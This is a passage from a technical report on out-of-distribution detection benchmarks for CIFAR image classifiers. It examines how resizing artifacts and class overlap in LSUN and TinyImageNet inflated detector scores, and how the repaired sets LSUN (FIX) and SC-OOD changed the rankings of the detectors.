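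| OOD set | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 50.2 / 91.0 | 17.9 / 94.1 | 1.2 / 99.7 | 0.4 / 99.9 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 59.0 / 91.0 | 32.1 / 94.0 | 2.9 / 99.5 | 1.3 / 99.7 |
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 53.6 / 91.4 | 31.3 / 93.1 | 8.0 / 98.6 | 3.3 / 99.2 |
| LSUN (crop) | 51.4 / 91.9 | 38.0 / 91.2 | 18.7 / 96.7 | 10.2 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7 / 86.4 | 58.0 / 85.8 | 58.4 / 88.2 | 67.1 / 79.0 |

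The Gram-matrix detector was the best of the four on every ODIN set and the worst on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was seven points below MSP's. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 1.2% of the LSUN (resize) images but 58.4% of the CIFAR-100 images. It still had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-100, but its lead over MSP shrank from nearly nine points to less than two.

The crops are informative because nobody resized them. They were harder to reject than the shrunken photographs for both detectors that use early layers. Liang and colleagues' interpretation predicts the opposite, because the crops are much further from the CIFAR images by MMD. The Mahalanobis detector accepted LSUN crops about 15 times as often as shrunken LSUN images. We would expect this if resizing noise was the strongest cue in the shrunken sets, although crops differ from whole scenes in many other ways.

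Sastry and Oore acknowledged that their method does poorly on what they called near-distribution outliers, such as CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier. They also left out both CIFAR pairs when they averaged results to compare versions of the detector. One of those comparisons suggests that a change that helps with the ODIN files can hurt with new classes. With ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, dividing each layer's total by its average had these effects:

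| Averaging step | FPR95 on LSUN (resize) | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 37.6 | 75.5 |
| Included | 3.0 | 67.8 |

Later layers in a ResNet have more channels and so contribute more deviations to the sum. Dividing by the average probably shifts weight from these layers to the early ones. If so, that shift made the detector much better at rejecting LSUN (resize) and worse at recognising new classes. With DenseNet, however, the division made almost no difference on either pair, so this pattern may be specific to the ResNet.

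Kim, Lee and Chung (2022), in *What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?*, ran the same four detectors again on networks they had trained. Their AUROCs show an even larger reversal when CIFAR-100 is the ID data:

| ID data | OOD set | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.6 | 95.4 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 81.0 |
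| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.3 | 92.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 62.6 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images per class | LSUN | 78.1 | 90.1 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 images per class | CIFAR-100 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 67.3 |

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the Mahalanobis detector beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 16 points on LSUN but trailed it by 16 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 gap depends on the implementation. Anirudh and Thiagarajan report an AUROC of 77.5% for the Mahalanobis detector with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution data, about the same as for ODIN.

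In the last two rows, the classifier was trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, so it had fewer examples to learn what the objects look like from. MSP's AUROC on LSUN fell by more than 15 points. The Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix detectors lost less than three points on LSUN, but the Mahalanobis detector lost 26 points on CIFAR-100. It apparently needed a well-trained network to tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, but not to reject LSUN. Lee and colleagues had already found that their detector kept working with little training data, or with many random training labels. They presented this as robustness, but it could also mean that the detector could succeed on their data with very little information about objects.

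The detectors may instead have relied on real differences in texture and colour. These are legitimate evidence that a picture is unfamiliar, since kitchens contain different surfaces from animals and vehicles. A detector that mainly detects such broad differences could do well on LSUN and badly on CIFAR-100 even if every image had been resized the same way. CIFAR-100's pickup trucks look a lot like CIFAR-10's larger trucks, and an average over an early layer is unlikely to distinguish them.

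### How much of the gap comes from resizing?

Anirudh and Thiagarajan also tested their detectors with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as a pair, again using ResNet-34, so we can estimate how much each explanation contributes. The nearest-neighbour and filtered LSUN images differ only in how they were resized. Replacing the filtered images with the other CIFAR dataset makes the classes more similar to the training classes and removes any remaining difference in source. The table gives AUROC.

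| ID data | Detector | LSUN, nearest-neighbour | LSUN, filtered | The other CIFAR dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gram matrix | 99.2 | 90.6–91.3 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 98.4 | 97.2–97.4 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram matrix | 94.4 | 79.0–81.5 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 89.3 | 74.9–76.8 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 90.5 | 81.2–82.7 | 79.9 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, resizing accounts for about half of the Gram-matrix detector's total fall and about one seventh of AMP's. With CIFAR-100, it accounts for 65% to 77% of the Gram-matrix detector's fall, depending on the filter, and 74% to 88% of AMP's. It accounts for all of the energy score's fall, since that detector did no better on properly resized scenes than on the CIFAR-10 classes. These fractions are crude, because a point of AUROC is harder to gain near 100% than near 80%, but they show that the answer depends heavily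 on the detector and the ID data.

Resizing cannot explain all of the detectors' performance. The Gram-matrix detector's AUROC on filtered LSUN images was still about 91% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and about 80% with CIFAR-100, far above the 50% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues found that all four of their detectors also stayed above chance on repaired versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet. Simple roughness is unlikely to explain the remaining separation, because Tack and colleagues' smoothness score was close to chance on properly resized images. The detectors may have responded to the unfamiliar rooms and buildings, or to subtler traces of the cameras, compression and filters used to produce the two collections.

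## Should a detector be credited for noticing a different image source?

The Gram-matrix detector rejected nearly all the speckled LSUN photographs but accepted almost half of the clean ones. Whether it deserves credit for the extra rejections depends on what a detector is for, which researchers disagree about. Suppose someone photographs a cat, shrinks the picture to 32 × 32 pixels by nearest-neighbour sampling, and gives it to a CIFAR-10 classifier. "Cat" is one of the ten classes, but the picture has speckle that CIFAR-10 images lack. Should the detector flag it?

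### Three verdicts on a speckled cat

On the distributional view, flagging the cat is correct. Liang and colleagues defined the task as deciding whether a test image comes from the training distribution, P, or a different one, Q. The definition doesn't mention classes. They pointed out that people who deploy a network often have very little control over the images it receives, so a changed camera or a corrupted file might matter even when the predictions still look sensible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly defines the term to cover any operational data from a distribution other than the training one.

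On the semantic view, flagging the cat is a false alarm. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argued that a classifier should tolerate changes in camera and compression, and that a detector should flag only changes that matter for the task. Their example was a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should recognise the bed, and would be biased if the kitchen made it less certain.

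On the failure-detection view, the detector should flag whatever the classifier is likely to get wrong, so flagging the cat is correct if the network labels it "frog" and a false alarm if it labels it "cat". In their 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel used MSP to find misclassified images as well as OOD ones.

| Image | Distributional | Semantic | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test cat, labelled "cat" | accept | accept | accept |
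| CIFAR-10 test cat, labelled "frog" | accept | accept | flag |
| Speckled cat, labelled "cat" | flag | accept | accept |
| Speckled cat, labelled "frog" | flag | accept | flag |
| Bedroom, with or without speckle | flag | flag | flag |

On all three views, a detector is right to reject the bedroom image, because any of the ten labels would be wrong. The same is true of the other images in LSUN (resize), which show rooms and buildings, whatever the reason for the rejection. The views differ on familiar objects from a new source, which the set wasn't built to include.

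Each view therefore needs different test data. A distributional test needs images from many kinds of changed sources, including images of familiar objects. A semantic test needs new classes from the same source, and familiar classes from new sources, which the detector must accept. A failure-detection test needs a record of whether the classifier was right about each image, so the detector's correct answers change whenever someone retrains the classifier.

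### Held-out classes instead of other datasets

Ahmed and Courville suspected that researchers were only getting better at telling datasets apart. They modelled CIFAR-10's colour values with a mixture of three bell curves per colour channel, and used the likelihood of an image's pixels as a detection score. On three of Liang and colleagues' sets, TinyImageNet (resize), LSUN (resize) and iSUN, this score reached an average precision of at least 99%. It reached 96.8% on TinyImageNet (crop) but only 58.1% on LSUN (crop), where most patches are nearly uniform in colour and texture. Measuring the amount of edge in each image gave about 87.5% on LSUN (crop). The resized sets may have been easy because resizing by copying pixels preserves very bright and very dark values that averaging would remove.

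To compute average precision, we sort the images from most to least suspicious, calculate the share of images so far that are OOD each time we reach an OOD image, and average those shares. A random ranking scores roughly the share of OOD images in the test. The ten invented scores from the start of this report have an average precision of 85%, close to their AUROC of 84%. If every ID image appeared ten times, AUROC would still be 84%, but average precision would fall to 54%, because each false alarm ranked above a bedroom would count ten times. Ahmed and Courville preferred average precision because they expected real anomalies to be rare.

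Each test in their alternative benchmark uses a single dataset. They train a classifier on nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, test whether a detector flags the tenth, and repeat this for every class. They do the same with STL-10, a similar set of larger pictures, and with five groups of closely related ImageNet classes, such as 12 hounds and six spiders. These are meant to resemble uses like spotting a new species in a naturalist's photographs. Holding out each class in turn makes the result depend less on any one split.

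The table gives average precision. Ahmed and Courville fixed ODIN's settings in advance, because tuning them would require examples of the anomalies.

| Dataset | Random ranking | MSP | ODIN | MSP, with rotation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 |
| Hounds | 8.3 | 23.9 | 25.9 | 24.7 |
| Cars | 10.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 | 21.7 |
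| Snakes | 11.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 20.2 |
| Spiders | 16.7 | 21.2 | 24.2 | 22.9 |
| Fungi | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 44.2 |

The colour model that had nearly perfect scores on the resized sets reached 11.2% on the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, barely above a random ranking. MSP did better, but its results ranged from 14.1% for automobiles to 49.1% for deer. ODIN's average lead over MSP was at most three points.

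The network in the last column also learned to predict how far a picture had been rotated. Ahmed and Courville expected this to encourage it to learn object shapes rather than just textures. On CIFAR-10, the rotation task raised classification accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8% and average precision on held-out cats from 38.1% to 53.1%. The gains on the ImageNet groups were small, often no larger than the variation between runs.

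They also warned that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection. Masking part of each training image raised CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly while average precision fell by half a point, but that drop is within the variation between runs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) gives stronger evidence from 56 versions of one network and 21 detectors. Detection improved with accuracy at first, but got worse among the most accurate versions.

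Testing on held-out classes doesn't remove every shortcut. Ahmed and Courville noted that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector might respond to the hand or the track rather than the snake or the car. The benchmark's images also all come from one source, so it doesn't test whether a detector accepts known classes from a different source, as the semantic view requires. A detector could do well on the benchmark and still reject the speckled cat.

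More recent results confirm that detecting a new image source and detecting a new class are separate abilities. In *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector built on a separate teacher network had an average FPR95 of 1.1% on images from outside the training domain, but 81.2% on new classes from within it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. Every detector based on a supervised classifier accepted most of these OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

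### A formal definition of semantic difference

The semantic view needs a rule for deciding which differences matter. Is an unfamiliar breed of dog OOD for a classifier that knows "dog"? Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, derived a rule from the training classes. In the simplest case, each class is a round cloud of points with centre μᵢ, and the semantic difference space is

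S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

S contains every direction in which the class centres differ, and the directions at right angles to S form the covariate space. They proved that, under some assumptions about training, a linear classifier ends up ignoring the covariate space entirely.

They illustrated this with four ID classes centred at (±2, ±2, 2, 2), which differ only in their first two coordinates. An OOD class at (2, 2, −2, −2) is 5.7 units from the ID class at (2, 2, 2, 2), but the two share their first two coordinates, and MSP's AUROC was 50.5%, close to chance. An OOD class at (0, 2, 2, 2) is only 2 units from the same ID class, but the difference lies in S, and MSP reached 78.4%.

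By this rule, an unseen dog breed is a fair OOD example for ImageNet, which has more than a hundred dog classes, but not for CIFAR-10, whose labels don't distinguish breeds. Long and colleagues tested this by training networks on 100 breeds and showing them 26 others. MSP's AUROC on the new breeds was 74.0% when each training breed had its own label. It fell to 51.4% when they merged the training breeds into one "dog" class and added 99 other kinds of object.

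The speckle on our cat should belong to the covariate space if it is unrelated to the ten classes. A classifier that ignored it would give the speckled cat the same output as a clean one, and MSP would accept both. Real networks don't always ignore such differences. Long and colleagues also ran ten detectors on a standard ImageNet classifier, and found that familiar objects with noise and other corruptions were about as easy to detect as objects from new classes. The average AUROC was 82% on ImageNet-C, which contains the corrupted images, and 80% on NINCO, which contains the new classes. They suggested that training had introduced unintended factors into S. If so, a benchmark builder can't work out from the labels alone which differences a network will respond to. The proof for nonlinear models also rests on strong assumptions, such as independent inputs.

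Another experiment supports the failure-detection view. Long and colleagues trained networks to classify 300 kinds of object in five visual styles, then showed them the same kinds in a sixth style. The KNN detector in the table compares an image's internal features with those of the most similar training images.

| New style | Accuracy, familiar styles | Accuracy, new style | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, KNN |
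|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw sketches | 69.4 | 14.5 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
| Infographics | 73.9 | 21.9 | 76.2 | 82.7 |
| Clip art | 70.8 | 61.7 | 53.0 | 73.7 |

MSP detected the new style best where the classifier failed most often. It hardly distinguished clip art from the familiar styles, and the classifier still recognised most of the clip art. That is a good result if the goal is to detect classifier failures, but on the distributional view MSP missed a change of source. On the semantic view, MSP was right to accept the clip art but wrong to flag the sketches. KNN responded more strongly to clip art than MSP did, so it came closer to detecting the change of source. Three styles are too few to establish a general rule, but these results show that the choice of view can change which detector looks better.

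### Can a classifier's outputs settle any of these questions?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from the question of whether an image comes from a different distribution, and argued that most detectors measure something else. The Mahalanobis detector measures whether an image's features are far from those of the training images, and MSP measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose.

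The Mahalanobis detector and MSP can both give the wrong answer even with a well-trained network. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. MSP can mistake ID photographs for OOD ones. When an ImageNet photograph shows several objects, the correct label is ambiguous, so confidence is low. Detectors that use the classifier's uncertainty separated such photographs from the hand-checked new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

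To estimate how much of the error a better score could fix, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the network's features for both ID and OOD images, although a real detector could not train on the OOD images. Even with the largest network, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. They called this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear methods.

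Modelling the training images directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose ID values follow a bell curve centred at 0 and OOD values follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. An accurate model of the ID data is centred at 0, and scoring by its likelihood gives an AUROC of about 86%, because −2 and 2 get the same score even though 2 is more likely to be OOD. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the ID data very badly but raises AUROC to about 92%, the best possible. The best score depends on where the OOD data are, which can't be learned from the training data.

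Li and colleagues wrote that many users would rather have a model that copes with noisy images or a new hospital's scanner than one that merely flags them. Coping and flagging can conflict. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on a set of outlier images, it got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy on familiar classes with covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

Their criticism of MSP is weaker on the failure-detection view, where a detector should measure something close to uncertainty about the label. The criticism still applies when the network confidently labels a dog "cat", which is an error on all three views.

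*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the argument without disputing it, and describes its own finding as complementary. It found that one benchmark had placed a class from the training data in its OOD set, and that correcting the protocol raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. That flaw could be fixed, but Li and colleagues' objection applies even to clean benchmarks.

### A resizing fault is a poor sample of real shifts

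Even if the distributional view is right and a detector should flag the speckled cat, LSUN (resize) is a poor test of that ability. It contains only one fault, which its makers apparently introduced by accident, so it wasn't chosen to represent the changes a deployed classifier would meet. The fault also appears only in the OOD images, whose subjects are unfamiliar too, so we can't tell from the score which difference the detector noticed.

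Resizing errors happen in deployed software, and catching them could be useful. Researchers could test whether a detector catches them by shrinking large photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes with several image libraries and measuring how often it flags each version. They would also need to test other image changes, since a detector that responds to speckle may miss blur or a shift in colour.

*CURE-OOD* (2026) tests models that predict patients' survival from medical scans, using shifts that arise in practice: changes in exposure time, pixel spacing, slice thickness and X-ray tube current. Under most of these shifts, the energy score ranked ID scans as more unfamiliar than OOD ones. This happened partly because survival models have a special output layer, so ordinary classifiers may not have this problem.

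## How were the faulty sets repaired?

In 2020, Tack and colleagues replaced the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images with new ones that they shrank properly. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also dealt with the many supposedly unfamiliar images that show classes the classifier knows.

### New images for LSUN and TinyImageNet

Tack and colleagues called their sets LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX). For LSUN (FIX), they drew 1,000 images at random from each of the ten scene classes in LSUN's training set. For ImageNet (FIX), they used the training set of ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. They left out the classes airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10, then drew 10,000 images from the remaining classes. Airliners and schooners overlap with CIFAR-10's airplane and ship classes. They presumably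 excluded parking meters because there is often a car next to them.

They shrank the images in both sets with torchvision's *Resize* function, which uses Pillow's properly widened filters. They published both the code and the images, so readers don't have to guess the method, as they do with Liang and colleagues' files.

The smoothness score, which measures how far an image's roughness is from the CIFAR-10 average, performed near chance on the new images. Its AUROC fell from 95.7% on LSUN (resize) to 44.1% on LSUN (FIX), and from 90.5% on TinyImageNet (resize) to 52.8% on ImageNet (FIX). An AUROC of 44.1%, slightly worse than chance, means that LSUN (FIX) images tend to be closer to the average roughness of CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own test images are, perhaps because few rooms and buildings are as plain as an airplane against a clear sky.

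### Scores on the old and new images

Tack and colleagues tested several detectors on both versions. Four of them train on CIFAR-10 images without class labels. Two of these learn to recognise how someone has rotated a picture, or rotated and shifted it, and GOAD learns from transformed pictures in a related way. The fourth is CSI, which the paper introduced. CSI trains a network to give similar features to two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture, and different features to different pictures. It treats a picture turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a different picture. The core of its score is

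s(x) = maxₘ sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

where z(x) stands for the features of image x, xₘ for a training image, and sim for the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. An image scores high if its features point in nearly the same direction as those of some training image and are large. The full score combines this quantity over all four rotations with a measure of how well the network recognises each rotation.

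The other detectors in the table use MSP on classifiers trained with labels. SupCLR trains a network to give images of the same class similar features. All figures are AUROC for a ResNet-18 network with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Training method | Class labels | LSUN (resize) | LSUN (FIX) | TinyImageNet (resize) | ImageNet (FIX) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | no | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
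| Rotation and shift | no | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| GOAD | no | 89.3 | 78.8 | 91.8 | 83.3 | 77.2 |
| CSI | no | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
| Standard classifier | yes | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| SupCLR | yes | 92.8 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| CSI with labels | yes | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 90.5 |

Every detector did worse on the repaired sets. On LSUN, the four detectors trained without labels lost between 7 and 12 points, and the three trained with labels lost between 1 and 4. SupCLR's loss of 1.2 points is within the variation between training runs. Training with labels may make a network rely more on features that distinguish objects and less on texture. However, the two groups also use different scores, so the table can't show whether the training or the score caused the difference.

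The repair changed which detector scored higher. The network that learned rotations and shifts, trained without labels, beat the standard classifier by two points on LSUN (resize) but trailed it by six on LSUN (FIX). On the ImageNet images, its lead of six points became a deficit of less than one point.

These comparisons reflect changes in both resizing and content, because the repaired sets contain different photographs. For LSUN, the difference in content is probably small, because both versions show the same ten kinds of scene and the repaired one only takes its images from the training split instead of the test split. The standard classifier's loss of 3.2 points is also close to what Anirudh and Thiagarajan found for MSP when they resized the same LSUN photographs in several ways.

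The ImageNet comparison is less reliable because the two sets contain different classes. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, including several dog breeds, while ImageNet (FIX) has only the 26 that remained after Tack and colleagues removed four. A CIFAR-10 classifier should be confident about a dog, so the dogs in TinyImageNet (resize) were hard to reject, and a set without them is an easier test. This would hide part of the effect of proper resizing. The standard classifier's score fell by less than one point between the two ImageNet sets, but the true effect of resizing on its score could be several points larger.

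### Familiar classes on the unfamiliar side

Yang and colleagues argued that it was impractical for the old benchmarks to require detectors to tell CIFAR's dogs from ImageNet's dogs. Their own benchmark, SC-OOD (for "semantically coherent"), defined the training distribution by its classes alone, which is the semantic view from the previous section. On this view, a TinyImageNet photograph of a dog is ID data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a detector that rejects it is wrong.

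They sorted the images in two steps. First, they looked for whole classes that matched. TinyImageNet has three cat classes (tabby, Egyptian and Persian) and six dog classes, including Chihuahua and German shepherd, and they marked every image in these classes as ID for CIFAR-10. Then they filtered individual images by hand, because a photograph from an unrelated class can still show a familiar object. One of their examples is a dog in a green bucket. For TinyImageNet, they used the validation images instead of the test images because the validation images have labels.

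The table gives the number of images that they moved to the ID side.

| Dataset | Images | Moved for CIFAR-10 | Moved for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

The paper's introduction puts the overlap between TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10 at around 15%, but the counted overlap is 12%. SC-OOD also includes three datasets that needed no changes: SVHN, whichever CIFAR dataset is not the ID data, and a set of close-up photographs of textures.

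The problem is larger for CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet and LSUN both overlap with its classes, and about a quarter of the images in each dataset show something from one of them, such as the beds in LSUN's bedrooms.

### What the overlap means for older results

The overlap puts a limit on how well a detector should be able to do on the original sets. Suppose that a share q of the OOD images shows familiar classes. A detector that responds only to classes would give those images the same range of scores as ID images. If it is otherwise perfect, it ranks every other OOD image below every ID image. A random ID image then outscores a random unfamiliar one every time, but outscores a familiar one only half the time, so

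AUROC = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

The same detector accepts 95% of the familiar OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so its FPR95 is 0.95q. The table compares these limits with the results Liang and colleagues reported for ODIN with DenseNet on the resized sets.

| ID data | OOD set | Best AUROC | Best FPR95 | ODIN's AUROC | ODIN's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 94.0 | 11.5 | 98.5 | 7.5 |
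| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 87.5 | 23.8 | 90.7 | 44.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 87.9 | 23.1 | 91.5 | 44.0 |

ODIN's AUROC is above the limit in all three rows, which is possible only if it gave familiar objects in the OOD images lower scores than familiar objects in CIFAR. Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix detector, with its averaging step, went further. Its FPR95 on LSUN (resize) was 3.0% with CIFAR-100 as ID data, whereas a detector that responded only to classes would have accepted 23.1% of the images.

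The limits assume that the shares also hold for the images Liang and colleagues used. Those were TinyImageNet's test images, which come from the same 200 classes as the validation images, so the shares should be close. A stronger objection is that a bed in the corner of a wide view of a bedroom doesn't look much like a CIFAR-100 picture of a bed, so a detector might reasonably give it a lower score. On the distributional view, the limits don't apply, because every image from another source is OOD.

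The covariate shift between CIFAR and the images that Yang and colleagues moved seems larger than they reported. They described it as negligible, but their ResNet-18 classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly and only 92.5% of the larger set that also contains the 1,207 TinyImageNet images. It must therefore have got only about 72% of the TinyImageNet images right. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives about 41% on the moved TinyImageNet images, compared with 76.7% on CIFAR-100's own. Some of these pictures may just be hard, like the dog in the bucket. But on the failure-detection view, a detector should flag more than half of the images that SC-OOD moved from TinyImageNet to the CIFAR-100 side, and the benchmark counts those flags as errors.

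### Resizing and relabelling, one step at a time

An experiment in the appendix of the SC-OOD paper separates the two repairs. It tests resizing alone, although Anirudh and Thiagarajan wrote that the benchmark came without such a test. Yang and colleagues started with TinyImageNet's test images, shrunk by nearest-neighbour sampling, and changed one thing at a time. They switched to the validation images, then to bilinear interpolation, and finally moved the familiar classes to the ID side.

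The table shows results with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC. MCD is Yu and Aizawa's detector, which trains on a mixture of unlabelled ID and OOD images. UDG is the method Yang and colleagues proposed.

| Detector | Test images, nearest-neighbour | Validation images, nearest-neighbour | Validation images, bilinear | Familiar classes moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 0.01 / 99.9 | 59.1 / 93.3 | 61.5 / 89.3 | 68.6 / 88.9 |
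| ODIN | 0.46 / 99.8 | 14.3 / 97.3 | 49.9 / 88.3 | 55.0 / 88.8 |
| Energy | 1.56 / 99.5 | 22.8 / 95.9 | 45.6 / 90.2 | 50.6 / 90.4 |
| UDG | 12.3 / 97.9 | 18.3 / 96.7 | 43.7 / 91.0 | 48.3 / 91.1 |

The switch to bilinear interpolation shows the effect of resizing most clearly, because the photographs stay the same. ODIN's FPR95 rose by 36 points, UDG's by 25 and the energy score's by 23. ODIN went from accepting one image in seven to accepting half. Anirudh and Thiagarajan did not test ODIN when they compared resizing methods, so this is the most direct evidence that it benefited from nearest-neighbour sampling. As in their experiment, the extra rejections with that method could come from either the noise or the damage to the pictures' content.

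The first step is hard to explain, because the test and validation images show the same 200 classes and swapping one for the other should hardly matter. Yet ODIN's FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 14.3%, and MCD's rose from almost zero to 59.1%. MCD may have been trained on images from the first set, since the method needs unlabelled OOD images. For ODIN, the two sets may have been processed differently, even though the paper describes both as nearest-neighbour. ODIN's starting figure is also much lower than the 7.5% that Liang and colleagues published for DenseNet on TinyImageNet (resize). So the total change from the first column to the last, which the paper presents in its introduction, doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the two repairs.

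Moving the familiar classes to the ID side raised every FPR95 by about five to seven points but barely changed AUROC, probably because the move has two opposite effects. Removing hard images from the OOD side helps the detector. But many of these images score lower than CIFAR-10's own, so adding them to the ID side lowers the threshold needed to accept 95% of ID images. AUROC averages over both effects, while FPR95 depends mostly on the low-scoring ID images.

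The four detectors' ranking by FPR95 reversed completely, with MCD falling from first to last and UDG rising from last to first. Yang and colleagues designed both UDG and the benchmark on which it ranked first, so other groups need to confirm the new ranking, but the old one clearly depended on how the images had been prepared.

### Average scores on SC-OOD

On the CIFAR-10 version of SC-OOD, Yang and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 52.0% for ODIN and 50.0% for the energy score. Anirudh and Thiagarajan reprinted both figures correctly when they tested their own detector, AMP, on the benchmark. The table adds MSP, which both comparisons omit and which appears only in the detailed results at the end of the SC-OOD paper. Each cell gives the average FPR95 and then the average AUROC over six OOD sets, using ResNet-18.

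| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.3 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 78.2 |
| ODIN | 52.0 / 82.0 | 81.9 / 78.0 |
| Energy | 50.0 / 83.8 | 81.7 / 79.3 |
| UDG | 36.2 / 93.8 | 75.5 / 79.6 |
| AMP | 36.8 / 92.4 | 70.3 / 82.2 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ODIN and the energy score did better than MSP on FPR95 but worse on AUROC, by seven and five points respectively. With CIFAR-100, the three were almost level, and on the rebuilt LSUN images alone, ODIN's AUROC was less than one point above MSP's. In the original ODIN paper, that lead was 21 points on LSUN (resize). The networks differ, so the repair may not account for all of the change.

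These averages don't measure the effect of the repairs, because half of each one comes from SVHN, the textures and the other CIFAR dataset, which did not change. UDG also had an advantage, because it trains on unlabelled images from TinyImageNet's training set, and TinyImageNet is one of the sources of the test images. UDG groups all its training images by similar features, and if more than 80% of a group belongs to one ID class, it adds the group's unlabelled images to that class. It then trains the network to give equal probabilities to every class on the remaining unlabelled images. AMP used no extra images and reached about the same FPR95 as UDG with CIFAR-10 and a lower one with CIFAR-100.

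### Are the original files still in use?

Researchers kept using the original files after the repaired ones became available. Anirudh and Thiagarajan described the resizing problem in detail in 2022 and tested their detector on SC-OOD, but their first table of results used the old benchmark, whose six OOD sets included iSUN and both versions of LSUN. Researchers need the old sets to compare a new detector with figures that others published years earlier.

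The practice continued until at least late 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detection scores on six OOD sets, including iSUN, "LSUN-cropped" and "LSUN-resize". They loaded the images through FD-Shifts, an existing evaluation framework. The names match Liang and colleagues' sets, so these are probably the original files, although someone could have rebuilt them under the same names.

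If they are the originals, the noise could affect how the sets were grouped as well as their scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far groups by comparing their features in CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. One of their four distance measures, the Fréchet distance, uses the same formula as FID, which is highly sensitive to careless resizing. Resizing noise could therefore place a set further from CIFAR than its content alone would. Different kinds of detector did best at different distances in their study, and part of that pattern might come from how the files were made. Three versions of CLIP ordered the sets in nearly the same way, but this doesn't rule out an effect from resizing, because all three used the same images.

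One paper can't show how common this is. A survey would have to examine the files, since many descriptions don't specify which version was used. "LSUN" alone, as listed in Lee and colleagues' 2018 paper, could refer to the resized images or the crops, and in a recent paper it could also refer to a repaired set. "iSUN" is less ambiguous because neither Tack and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues repaired that dataset.

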